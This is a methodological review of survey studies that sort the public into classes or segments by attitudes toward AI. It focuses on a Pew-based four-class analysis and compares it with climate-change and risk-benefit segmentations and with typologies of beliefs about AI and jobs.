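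Entropy measures how clearly the model separates people into classes. It is 1 if everyone belongs to some class with certainty and 0 if everyone is equally likely to belong to any of them. The worked example scores about 0.60, below the usual benchmark of 0.80. But entropy is calculated only from the membership probabilities. *Describing complex disease progression using joint latent class models* (2022) notes that it doesn't measure how well the model fits, and that BIC has the opposite weakness, since it can favour classes that overlap heavily.

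Researchers also tend to reject solutions with very small classes, often those under 5% of the sample, and to ask whether each class makes sense. These two criteria matter most in large samples, where almost any extra class passes a significance test. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) reports a likelihood-ratio test with p < 0.001 for every added class, up to the fifth, so the test did not help in choosing the number of classes. But BIC rose at five classes, the smallest class had 0.8% of the data, and the fifth class mostly split an existing one into higher and lower levels of the same thing.

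That last reason is good and applies equally to the first four classes of any solution. The false groups in Toffalini and colleagues' simulation also differed mostly in level.

### A continuum that fits equally well

A population without any classes can reproduce the table as exactly as the two classes in the worked example do. Suppose each person has the same probability of saying yes to all three items, but this probability varies between people from 0 to 1. Suppose also that it is below 0.25 for 21% of people, between 0.25 and 0.5 for 17%, between 0.5 and 0.75 for 29%, and above 0.75 for 33%. A smooth curve with those shares can give three, two, one and no yes answers in the same proportions as the two classes. (One such curve is 0.9 + 1.116t + 0.3t² − 1.26t³, where t is twice the probability minus 1.) This population has no gap between camps, because even at its lowest point the curve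 is more than half its average height.

With three items, then, researchers could not tell these two populations apart, however large the sample. More items would help, because with 20 items, people in the two classes would mostly give about 4 or about 16 yes answers, while people along the curve would give every number from 0 to 20 fairly often.

Researchers who fit only latent class models never compare them with models that include continuous factors. Lubke and Neale simulated data from populations with classes, with continuous factors, and with both. They found that fitting only latent class models may produce too many classes when continuous factors cause the correlations in the data. Each class then describes one range of a continuous scale. When the researchers also fitted the competing models and compared them, they could usually tell which kind of model had produced the data, provided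 that the classes were far enough apart and contained enough people.

Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data*, argue that most psychological questionnaires violate local independence by design, because researchers choose items that correlate strongly. They also argue that LCA tends to split large groups too finely and that choosing the number of classes by BIC is unreliable in practice. Their alternative method links people with similar answers into a network and looks for communities in it. But its simplest form also failed on simulated people from a single population with one dominant dimension, splitting them into a high half and a low half.

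After correcting for this, Armanetti and colleagues applied their method to 14 widely used psychological scales. Only a few showed clear subgroups. The others gave mixed results or were compatible with a single population. None of these results concerns opinions on AI, but they show that researchers can look for groups in questionnaire responses without assuming in advance that any exist.

### The rival model: one or two dimensions

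The simplest alternative to classes is a single dimension of concern. Each person has a position on it, and people at higher positions are more likely to give worried answers. Items differ in how much concern it takes to agree with them and in how closely they track the dimension. This model also assumes local independence, but among people at the same position rather than in the same class.

A second dimension allows for people whose views don't all rise and fall together. Someone may be very worried about AI taking jobs and still trust it to make important decisions, because they expect it to decide well. A model with separate dimensions for concern and trust can describe this person without needing a special class for them. Researchers can also combine classes with dimensions, so that members of the same class still differ by degree.

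One dimension may well be too few to describe public attitudes towards AI. Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, factor-analysed more than 50 items that Pew put to over 5,000 Americans in November 2021. They found 12 factors, most of them with low to moderate correlations. Four were about facial recognition: its use for public surveillance, its use by police, its commercial uses and its possible biases. The number 12 partly reflects the method. Urbina and Smirnov decided how many factors to keep by using a plot of the eigenvalues and the same eigenvalue rule that Q researchers use, and the survey included large blocks of questions about particular technologies. But a low correlation between two factors is hard to explain if people differ only in how much they have of one general attitude.

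A result like this is evidence against a single scale, but not for distinct types, because people can differ along several dimensions and still be spread smoothly across all of them.

The clearest sign of distinct types in a latent class analysis would be classes whose profiles cross. For example, one class might be extremely worried about jobs and indifferent to bias, while another is the reverse. A single scale of worry could not produce both profiles, although two dimensions could. When the profiles never cross, and each class is more worried than the last about everything, the obvious alternative explanation is that the classes differ only in their overall level of worry.

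### Four classes of concern in a Pew survey

The most detailed application to AI risk is by Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, who used a Pew survey of US adults from August 2024. Of the 5,410 respondents, 5,255 answered all nine items in the analysis. Six of the items asked how concerned people were, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", about

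- bias in decisions made by AI
- people using AI to impersonate others
- misuse of personal information
- inaccurate information from AI
- less connection between people
- loss of jobs.

The other three questions were about whether respondents were more excited or more concerned about AI in general, whether they trusted it to make important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough.

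Those items allow 421,875 combinations of answers. The respondents gave 3,197 of them, so most combinations that occurred came from only one or two people. Rafe and colleagues reduced these combinations to four classes, which the table lists from least to most concerned.

| Class | Share | Six concern items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | 38% trust AI with important decisions; 44% more excited than concerned |
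| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | 54–76% "somewhat" concerned | 46% distrust AI; 44% want more regulation |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | 48–59% "very" concerned | 68% distrust AI; 65% want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | 74–94% "extremely" concerned | 79% distrust AI; 67% want more regulation |

The names make these groups sound more different than they are. Moderate Skeptics typically answered "somewhat concerned" to all six items, Concerned Pragmatists "very concerned", and the Extreme Alarm class "extremely concerned", so each class is about one step further along the answer scale than the one before. The class called "ambivalent" was the least concerned of the four, the most excited and the most trusting. Rafe and colleagues chose that name because the class's answers were widely spread, but a reader who saw only the label would expect its members to fall in the middle.

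### Why four?

BIC did not pick out four classes. It kept falling all the way to seven, the largest number that Rafe and colleagues tried.

| Classes | BIC | Fall from previous model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,064 | – | – |
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 | 0.789 |

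They argue that the BIC curve has a clear bend at four classes, because adding the fifth class improved BIC by 39% less than adding the fourth. By that measure, the bends at three and six are sharper, since the fourth class improved BIC by 69% less than the third, and the seventh by 82% less than the sixth. Entropy was also higher with five classes than with four, and both likelihood-ratio tests supported each additional class up to the seventh.

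The deciding factor against five classes was the size of the smallest, which held 1.5% of the sample, or about 79 people. That is too few to estimate 30 answer probabilities with much confidence, so the decision was reasonable. But it doesn't show that four is the true number, because a minimum size of 5% keeps any group that small out of the results, even though 1.5% of American adults is some four million people.

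If the classes were slices of a continuum, we would also expect the BIC to keep falling as classes were added. Each additional slice approximates the continuum slightly better, and in a sample of more than 5,000, that gain can outweigh the penalty across many added classes. Real classes whose members vary somewhat could produce the same pattern.

### The broken assumption

Local independence failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of items. Among people in the same class, answers to the two items in each of these pairs were still related, so the classes did not fully explain the relation.

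Rafe and colleagues accept this as a limitation but don't think it invalidates the four classes. They say the violations form two blocks, one among the six concern items and one among the three general items, and note that people often give related answers to questions just because the questions share an answer scale. This can explain at most 18 of the 26 violations, because six items make 15 pairs and three items make 3. At least eight violations must therefore link a concern item with a general one, and those have different answer scales.

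Variation in concern within each class would explain both kinds of violation. Some people in the "very concerned" class lean towards "somewhat" and others towards "extremely", and those who lean towards "extremely" on privacy also do so on jobs and are more likely to distrust AI. The study's correlations also seem to fit one fairly strong dimension of concern, with trust and regulation more loosely related to it. On a measure of association from 0 to 1, the six concern items scored between 0.33 and 0.45 with one another, and between 0.09 and 0.27 with the three general items.

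The failure also makes the reported accuracy of the sorting, which averaged 0.893 across the four classes, less reliable. Membership probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 when the model treats related answers as separate evidence, as in the example with the duplicated question.

### The case for the four classes

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form "qualitatively distinct" groups rather than varying along a single continuum, and they support this with several checks. When they dropped each of the nine items in turn and fitted four classes to the other eight, they recovered the same structure every time, and no class share moved by more than 8.5 percentage points. When they analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, the profiles had a similarity of 0.96, above their threshold of 0.85 (1 means identical). They also reached the same best solution from 50 random starting points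 as from 1,000.

These checks show that the result isn't a fluke of one question, one party or one unlucky set of starting values. But a shift of 8.5 points is large relative to a class that contains only 10.6% of people, and the lowest similarity between the parties was 0.79, below the researchers' own threshold. The more serious problem is that data from a continuum would also pass every check. The 100 people spread evenly along a scale of concern, for example, would show the same two camps in every new sample.

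Rafe and colleagues did not fit a model with one or two continuous dimensions, which is the comparison that could settle the matter. Four classes need 123 parameters for these nine items, while a standard one-dimensional model needs only 39 and a two-dimensional one 47. Compared with the one-dimensional model, the four-class model's 84 extra parameters add about 720 points to its BIC penalty, so a single dimension could fit noticeably worse and still have the better score. Pew publishes the survey data, so anyone with the right software could run the test.

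### What the classes predict

The same survey asked about driving, so Rafe and colleagues could check whether the classes predict anything outside AI. They first had to account for people being put in the wrong class. In the worked example, suppose that 70% of the worried class and 30% of the unworried class support a law. If a researcher puts everyone in their more probable class and compares the two groups, support will appear to be 67% and 36%, a gap of 31 points instead of 40. Rafe and colleagues used a standard correction that estimates how often this happens and reverses the effect.

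The classes differed on all nine driving questions. The Extreme Alarm class rated speeding, drunk driving and four other hazards as more serious than any other class did, with the Concerned Pragmatists next, and also reported the most road rage. The differences were modest. The largest gap between any two classes, on drivers distracted by their phones, was 0.26 on a three-point scale. Rafe and colleagues take the link between class and driving answers as support for the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's deeper values shape what they fear. The link might also come from people who choose the strongest answer to any survey question.

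Either way, the result mostly follows the order of concern, so a single concern score might have predicted it equally well, but Rafe and colleagues didn't test this. The one clear exception is a question about whether AI or people drive better, where the ratings don't rise or fall steadily with concern. Moderate Skeptics rated human drivers most favourably, at 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.47 for Concerned Pragmatists, 2.42 for Extreme Alarm and 2.32 for AI Ambivalent.

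This is the best evidence in the study that the classes differ in more than degree. Rafe and colleagues attribute it to trust, saying that Moderate Skeptics have the second-highest distrust of AI. But in their own figures this class ranks third, at 46%, behind the two more concerned classes, at 68% and 79%. If distrust explained the ratings, those two classes should have favoured human drivers even more. The exception therefore remains unexplained, and it appears in only one of nine questions. It matters in practice because Rafe and colleagues advise self-driving car companies to focus on building trust among Moderate Skeptics.

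Demographics and politics only weakly predicted which class a person belonged to. Ten characteristics, including age, sex, education, race, party and ideology, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, meaning that they improved the log-likelihood by only 2.5%. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and people aged 65 or over had about half the odds of those aged 30 to 49. Rafe and colleagues see the low pseudo-R² as a sign that the classes cut across ordinary social categories, and Bao and colleagues similarly found little demographic difference between five segments in an earlier survey. This interpretation seems right, but it doesn't help to decide whether the classes are distinct types or different degrees of concern, because a continuous score for concern could be just as weakly related to age or party.

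### Types or degrees, and of what

The published evidence suggests that the four classes are best read as degrees of concern. Answers to the six main items rise together across the classes, the broken assumption points to variation within each class, and BIC gives no reason to stop at four. Answers to the question about driving hint at a second dimension, though. The classes are still a useful summary, showing that about 29% of American adults were close to the top of the scale on every concern in the survey and only about one in ten were mostly near the bottom. But "somewhat", "very" and "extremely" concerned would be more accurate names than "skeptics", "pragmatists" and "alarm".

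The classes also represent degrees of concern about a limited set of harms. None of the nine items covered losing control of AI, human extinction or how capable AI will become, and only the one on regulation dealt with remedies. Someone who thinks AI will be too weak to threaten anyone's survival and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could both choose "extremely concerned" for six items and be placed in the same class.

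## Segments of the public by perceived risk and benefit

The survey questions that Rafe and colleagues analysed were mostly about harms, so the answers could not show whether the people who fear AI most also expect the least good from it. Other researchers have measured perceived risks and benefits separately and then looked for groups, which they usually call segments. The best-known precedent comes from research on climate change, where researchers have divided Americans into six types since 2008.

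### Global Warming's Six Americas

In *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2011) divided American adults into six segments to help campaigners choose their audiences. They surveyed 2,164 adults in the autumn of 2008 and applied latent class analysis to 36 items on beliefs about global warming, involvement in the issue, behaviour and preferred policies.

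| Segment | Share | Worry (1–4) | Thought given to the issue (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Concerned | 33% | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Cautious | 19% | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1.12 | 2.82 |

Maibach and colleagues describe the segments as a continuum, and worry falls at every step from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. Engagement follows a different pattern, as *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, a study of Australian households, also notes. The Disengaged have thought about global warming least, while the Dismissive have thought about it slightly more than the Concerned have. The segments therefore differ along at least two dimensions, but these averages give no evidence of gaps between them.

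The analysis doesn't establish that there are six segments. Maibach and colleagues tried only five, six and seven, a range they chose for its practical value. Seven fitted slightly better (a BIC of 132,331, against 132,695 for six), but they found six easier to interpret. Six may be a reasonable choice for a campaigner, but the researchers didn't check whether a continuous scale would fit as well.

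The segments predict more than the answers that define them. They accounted for 41% of the variation in support for nine climate policies, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographic characteristics. Some of this is unsurprising, since the 36 items already included general questions about how much the government, companies and citizens should do. The researchers also entered the segments into this calculation as a single number that rose to 6 for the Alarmed, so they showed only that a six-point scale of concern predicts support for policies. It remains open whether the types add anything to such a scale.

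The six types reappear in every later wave because researchers assign new respondents to the original types instead of fitting the model again. Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018), in *Six Americas short survey*, explain that the categories from the 2008 survey were used in all the national surveys that followed, 14 in total by 2016. This procedure fixes the number of segments regardless of how public opinion changes, but their sizes can vary. Climate Advocacy Lab reports that the Cautious shrank from 23% of Americans in 2014 to 18% in 2024, while the Alarmed and Concerned together grew from 47% to 54%.

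Chryst and colleagues also found that four questions could replace the original 36. They ask how worried people are about global warming, how much they think it will harm them personally, how much they think it will harm future generations, and how important the issue is to them. The answers correctly placed between 70% and 87% of each segment's members. This result is much less surprising if the six types are mainly steps on a scale of concern than if they are distinct ways of thinking. When 241 people answered the short survey again two to three weeks later, their two placements correlated at 0.66, so a good deal of movement between segments is possible.

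Researchers who developed new segmentations in other countries found different numbers of segments. According to Chryst and colleagues, one Australian study found four segments and another six, a German study found five with no dismissive group, and a study in Singapore found three. Kácha, Vintr and Brick, in *Four Europes*, found four using survey data from 23 countries, and *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* reports five. Countries may really differ, but the researchers also asked different questions. The German team included media consumption, and the first Australian team concentrated on knowledge and concern, so nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the public.

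### Five segments before ChatGPT

*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) used latent class analysis to group 2,700 American adults by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

| Segment | Perceived risks and benefits |
|---|---|
| Negative | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | Both high |
| Tepid | Benefits slightly outweigh risks |
| Ambiguous | Both moderate |
| Indifferent | Both low |

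*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) evidently describes the same survey, which YouGov ran in February and March 2020. Respondents rated how risky and how beneficial AI would be for democratic society, for most Americans and for themselves, on five-point scales from "not at all" to "very". They also judged how likely AI was to bring five benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and five harms, such as job losses and threats to personal liberties. No question mentioned extinction or loss of control. The closest was whether AI would "change what it means to be human", which 39% thought likely, very likely or certain.

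The five segments are best treated as a historical record of opinion from more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Most respondents said they knew little about AI. Fewer than 15% felt mostly or very informed about its science, uses, impacts or regulation, and the average respondent answered about four of nine factual questions correctly. The survey's list of everyday AI products included voice assistants, traffic apps and robotic vacuum cleaners. Even the most favourable segment was only lukewarm about AI.

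Many people saw both risks and benefits, as the same survey's overall percentages show without a latent class analysis. 76% thought AI at least somewhat risky for democratic society and 65% thought it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 41% must have given both answers. But fewer than 20% rated AI mostly or very beneficial for society, for most Americans or for themselves.

### Hong Kong, South Korea and sentient machines

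For *Perils, power and promises* (2024), Shum and Lau surveyed 740 smartphone users aged 45 or over in Hong Kong in June 2023. They used an established questionnaire on attitudes to AI. The questionnaire's negative half covers worry, mistrust and lack of control, among other things, according to *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, a study of students' views of ChatGPT. Shum and Lau reduced the answers to three scores, for AI's perils, power and promises, and applied latent profile analysis, the version of latent class analysis for continuous scores. "Enthusiasts", 18.4% of the sample, scored high on power and promises and low on perils. "Skeptics", 12.3%, had the opposite pattern. The other 69.3%, the "Indecisive", were moderate on all three.

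These profiles look much like a single scale of favourability with a large middle. If attitudes followed a bell curve, cutting it one standard deviation either side of the average would produce groups of 16%, 68% and 16%. Enthusiasts also had the highest social status and were the most comfortable with technology, followed by the undecided and then the sceptics. There may still be three distinct types of people, but the published profiles give no particular reason to think so.

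The South Korean typology is weaker. In *Who Wants to Try AI?*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed data that a telecommunications company supplied from a February 2023 survey of 625 people. They built profiles from three scores: respondents' general trust in AI, their opinion of their telecommunications provider, and their awareness of technology issues such as a lawsuit over broadband fees. The groups were the Confident (41.4%), the Balanced (34.8%), the Cautious (14.7%), the Enthusiastic (8%) and the Uninterested (1%).

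On a five-point question about trust in AI, the Enthusiastic averaged exactly 5, the Confident exactly 4, and the Balanced and the Uninterested both exactly 3. An average of 5 means that everyone in the group gave the top answer. The profiles evidently sort people by their answers to this one question. Those who answered 1 or 2 form the Cautious group, which averaged 1.86. The Uninterested are six people who also answered 3 but had a very low opinion of their telecommunications provider.

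Lee and colleagues chose five profiles because BIC fell abruptly from 4,857 with four to 4,078 with five. But their published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate the BIC of a simpler four-profile model, with one profile for people who answered 1 or 2 and one each for the answers 3, 4 and 5. Its BIC is about 4,060, which is lower, and therefore better, than that of the five-profile model. The estimation procedure probably stopped before reaching the best four-profile solution. If so, the separate profile for six people has no statistical support, and the other four add little information beyond people's answers to the original question.

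In the Charles University master's thesis *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, Mendelová (2023) looked for groups with different views on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences. The thesis used a late 2021 survey of 1,232 American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Most questions were about how people should treat sentient AI, including whether to grant it legal rights, but some were about whether AI could harm people in the United States or future generations. Across all respondents, 69% thought AI might harm future generations and 58% supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

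Mendelová analysed six sets of questions separately, dividing people into three classes each time so that she could combine the results. She then ran a final analysis on those class memberships, which also used three classes. The oldest class was divided over AI's welfare but tended to think sentient AI dangerous. The youngest class favoured protecting sentient AI and saw it as a danger to future people but not to themselves. The third class, which had the most contact with AI, also generally favoured protection.

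The first set of questions asked about six possible bans, and the analysis sorted respondents into three classes. One class gave a mixture of agreement and disagreement, another was uncertain about everything, and the third chose the extremes at both ends of the scale. Mendelová concluded that there might be no real classes in these answers, since the analysis had separated respondents by how they filled in the questionnaire. She used these class memberships in the final analysis, so some of the difference in response style may have carried over into her three final groups.

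### Segments made for campaigns and policymakers

Organisations that want to influence AI policy have begun to publish their own segmentations of the public. The most substantial with a published method is Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which sorts British adults into six mindsets by how worried and hopeful they are about AI and who they think will win and lose from it. YouGov collected the data in December 2025 from 2,911 adults, with extra respondents from two ethnic minorities and from marginal constituencies. Diffusion.Au's earlier *California AI Compass* used factor and cluster analysis to look for underlying beliefs in a survey of 1,400 Californians.

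*The UK AI Compass* presents the six mindsets as better predictors of policy views, voting and reactions to messages than demographics are. But demographics barely predicted Rafe and colleagues' classes, so almost any question about AI would probably be a better predictor. A more useful test would compare the mindsets with a simple score for how worried people are about AI. On some policies there is also little disagreement for the mindsets to predict, since 85% of the British sample wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

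Other campaign segments cover only promising audiences, not the whole public. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), based on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, describes the five groups closest to taking civic action on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to identify two segments, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as receptive to messages about everyday harms. Such lists can help a campaign, but they don't show the full range of worldviews because they leave out people who disagree or don't care.

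| Study | Date and place | Sample | Items | Groups | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Early 2020, US | 2,700 adults | Perceived risks and benefits | 5 | No |
| Mendelová | Late 2021, US | 1,232 adults | Treatment of sentient AI, animals and the environment; harm from AI | 3 | Harm to future people, but not extinction |
| Lee and colleagues | February 2023, South Korea | 625 members of an online panel | Trust in AI, opinion of telecommunications provider, awareness of technology issues | 5 | No |
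| Shum and Lau | June 2023, Hong Kong | 740 smartphone users aged 45 or over | Perils, power and promises of AI | 3 | Lack of control, as one theme |
| Rafe and colleagues | August 2024, US | 5,255 adults | Six harms, excitement, trust, regulation | 4 | No |
| Diffusion.Au | December 2025, UK | 2,911 adults | Worry, hope, winners and losers | 6 | Not among the sorting topics |

### Which groups come back

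Studies find a worried or distrustful group, called the Negative in the United States, the Skeptics in Hong Kong and the Cautious in South Korea, as well as a favourable group. This is weak evidence for two types of people, because any scale of opinion has two ends. The sizes of the groups also depend heavily on how the researchers defined them. In 2023 about 49% of the South Korean sample were Confident or Enthusiastic, while only 18.4% of the Hong Kong sample were Enthusiasts. The South Korean figure includes everyone who answered 4 out of 5 to one question, whereas the Hong Kong group had to score high on two measures and low on a third. The Hong Kong sample was also older.

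The disengaged groups have less in common than their names suggest, and should not be counted as three examples of the same type. In the climate research, the Disengaged are people who have thought little about the issue and often answer "don't know". People in Bao and colleagues' Indifferent segment see little risk and little benefit. The South Korean Uninterested group consists of six dissatisfied telephone customers.

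Researchers use "ambivalent" in three ways. Bao and colleagues use it for people who see high risks and high benefits, which is the only use that fits the ordinary sense of being pulled in two directions. Shum and Lau write that most of their sample held an ambivalent view, but the scores were moderate on everything, which is closer to what Bao and colleagues call ambiguous. The "AI Ambivalent" class that Rafe and colleagues report was the least concerned of their four.

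Only one of the AI studies clearly reports an ambivalent group in this sense, but that is weak evidence of how common such people are, because researchers can find them only by measuring hopes and fears separately. Lee and colleagues asked a single general question about AI, so their data could not identify anyone as both hopeful and afraid. Shum and Lau measured both in Hong Kong and found no profile high on both perils and promises, which is the best evidence among these studies that such a group may not appear everywhere.

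### Why ambivalence needs a second dimension

Suppose Gita rates both the risks and the benefits of AI at 5 out of 5, Hugo rates both at 3, and Ines rates both at 1. Subtracting risks from benefits gives all three a score of zero, and averaging the benefit rating with the reversed risk rating also gives them identical scores. Yet Gita might want public money for AI in hospitals and strict safety rules for its developers, while Ines might see no need for either. A single scale from favourable to unfavourable cannot show this difference, however carefully researchers measure attitudes.

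A net score would also have hidden the differences between three of the five segments in the 2020 American survey. All three perceive roughly balanced risks and benefits, so they would score near the middle, but the ambivalent segment rates both as high, the ambiguous segment as moderate and the indifferent segment as low. Ambivalence is therefore stronger evidence against a single dimension than anything in Rafe and colleagues' four classes, which differ mostly in how concerned they are about the same harms.

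It is not an argument for a separate type of person. If perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated and people were spread smoothly across both, a quarter of them would still be above the median on each. For scores that follow bell curves, the share above both medians is

1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π,

where r is the correlation between risk and benefit. With a fairly strong negative correlation of −0.5, the share is still one in six, and it reaches zero only at −1. An ambivalent corner therefore exists in almost any population with two dimensions, whether or not a gap separates it from everyone else.

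People's habits in answering questionnaires could also create this pattern. Someone who tends to pick high answers will appear to see high risks and high benefits, someone who prefers the middle will look ambiguous, and someone who picks low answers will look indifferent. These three profiles resemble the answering styles in Mendelová's first set of questions fairly closely. Researchers could check whether ambivalent respondents also give high answers to unrelated questions on the same scale, and whether they support both investment in AI and restrictions on it.

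Some people are very likely ambivalent about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI, often in the same people. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also describes Americans as ambivalent, although national percentages can look mixed even when individuals are not ambivalent. A person can plausibly hope that AI will cure diseases while fearing what else it will do, and the Ipsos result suggests that many people have such mixed feelings.

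### Ambivalent, indifferent or unsure

A person who says "don't know" differs from both Gita and Ines because they have not formed a judgement on the question. Pew Research Center (2025) separates these responses better than most surveys do. In its survey, 53% of Americans said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, 16% said AI would improve it, 16% said neither, and a similar share were not sure. Without a "not sure" option, that last group would have had to choose another answer, probably "neither". The 2020 risk and benefit scales had no such option, so some people who chose "somewhat" may have had no opinion.

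Climate research shows that averages can mislead when many people don't answer. On the harm that global warming will do to future generations, the Disengaged, who are the Americans least interested in the issue, average 4.00 on a four-point scale, slightly above the Alarmed at 3.98. This is probably because most of the Disengaged said "don't know", so their average reflects only the few who gave a definite answer.

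How researchers contact people can also change how many are classed as Disengaged. Chryst and colleagues note that people say "don't know" less often on the telephone than online, and that this answer is important for identifying the Disengaged. When they applied their four questions to a telephone survey in Colorado, they correctly placed only 62% of that segment, the lowest figure for any of the six.

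The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to inform or consult the public. The Disengaged are the segment most likely to say they could easily change their minds about global warming, and information might help them form a view. People who already see large risks and large benefits may know the arguments well and need a chance to say which risks are worth taking. If a survey reports both groups as "undecided", officials could easily send information to people who wanted to be consulted.

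## Theories of who wins and loses from AI, and the remedies they lead to

Ratings of AI's risks and benefits don't show which effects people expect. Someone who rates both as large might expect cheaper goods for shoppers and fewer jobs for workers, or better medicines for patients and more convincing fraud. Some political scientists therefore ask about causal beliefs, meaning what people think AI does to prices, product quality, firms, wages and hiring, and whether they expect it to replace workers or assist them.

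Two people can have the same low opinion of AI but different beliefs about how it will cause harm. Suppose Jonas and Kira both think AI will be bad for office workers. Jonas expects it to do their work better and more cheaply. Kira expects it to do the work badly and thinks managers will use it anyway to save money. Jonas might want a tax on automation, while Kira might want companies to pay for the mistakes their software makes. If people reason like this, a typology of causal beliefs should predict both which remedy they want and how much they dislike AI.

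### Substituters, Complementers, Skeptics and Uncertains

The main study of these beliefs, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026), uses a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from November 2023. Respondents said whether they expected AI to complement or replace workers, raise or lower wages, and increase or decrease hiring (Magistro, 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). They also answered questions about consumer prices and product quality (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

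Latent class analysis of the answers produced four classes. "Substituters" expect AI to replace workers, push down wages and increase inequality while companies benefit, and they expect consumers to lose as well. "Complementers" expect it to make workers more capable and the economy bigger, with lower prices and better products. Substituters were the larger of these two groups and Complementers only slightly smaller, according to Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024), in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*

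The other two classes, "Uncertains" and "Skeptics", are harder to tell apart. Uncertains are unsure where the technology will lead. Magistro describes Skeptics as highly doubtful about AI's promised effects, but *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Magistro's plan to follow these beliefs over time, describes them as lacking decisive views. If the Skeptics mostly chose middling answers, the class may mix people who expect AI to change little with people who have no settled view.

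Class membership also predicted which policies people wanted. Substituters were more likely to support measures that delay job loss or shield existing jobs, such as automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers favoured measures that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one.

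The sizes of the classes may have changed since 2023. Gallup (2026) found that, after improving for two years, Americans' attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs.

Nobody can infer what a person believes about catastrophe from these beliefs about the economy. A Complementer may expect AI to make accountants more productive for a decade and still think that a later system could escape human control, while a Substituter may expect AI to take most office jobs and regard human extinction as science fiction. Even people who expect AI to replace workers don't necessarily expect it to become very capable, since Kira expects replacement by software that does the job badly. *The Coming AI Backlash*, the researchers' article for Foreign Affairs, which Vandenbroeck reposted, reports that respondents in the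 same survey ranked losing their jobs above every other concern about AI, including its military use. But a person can rank jobs first and also believe that AI threatens human survival.

### Canadian politicians and their constituents

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, using parallel surveys and latent class analysis. The politicians most often saw technology as complementing workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to see it as replacing workers and preferred protection against short-term harm.

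One possible explanation is that politicians differ from the public in other ways. If they are better educated, for example, and educated people generally expect AI to assist them, then the gaps reflect education and have little to do with politics. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the make-up of the two groups. This makes the explanation less likely, but researchers can adjust only for characteristics that a survey measures. People who run for office may, for example, be unusually hopeful about what long-term policy can achieve, which could shape both their view of technology and their choice of remedy.

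Politicians in communities with high exposure to earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. This suggests that beliefs about technology's economic effects depend partly on what people see around them, not only on temperament, although voters in those communities may also elect more pessimistic candidates.

The Canadian surveys link the same beliefs to the same kinds of remedy as Borwein and colleagues do, among both policymakers and the public. Local councillors who expect AI to assist workers may therefore offer training courses to residents who expect it to replace workers and want their current jobs protected.

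### Whether the types are more than optimism

A simpler interpretation is that Complementers like AI and Substituters don't. This has some support, because Complementers expect both workers and consumers to gain, while Substituters expect both to lose. A person could easily expect AI to hurt workers but help consumers, since a firm that replaces workers with cheaper machines can cut its prices, yet none of the four classes holds this view.

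Substituters may have a coherent theory in which firms replace their staff and keep the savings, or they may dislike AI and give the gloomy answer to every question. A large class that expected both job losses and cheaper, better products would have been much stronger evidence that people reason about mechanisms, because general optimism could not produce that combination of answers.

The link to remedies is better evidence that the classes differ in more than how worried they are. If worry were the only difference, Substituters should want more of every policy that might help workers, including retraining. Borwein and colleagues found instead that Substituters leaned towards delay and Complementers towards adaptation. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, reports that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect better earnings and job prospects,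 and argues that this could weaken support for redistribution. Complementers also expect gains, yet they favour wage insurance, so the two findings are hard to explain with a single scale of optimism.

The contrast between delay and adaptation is probably one of emphasis, though. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, people who had read scenarios about either AI or offshoring supported retraining most, at an average of about 4 on a five-point scale, followed by regulation. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Retraining could hardly have scored so well if Substituters, one of the two main classes, had opposed it, so apparently most people want retraining and Substituters also want protection.

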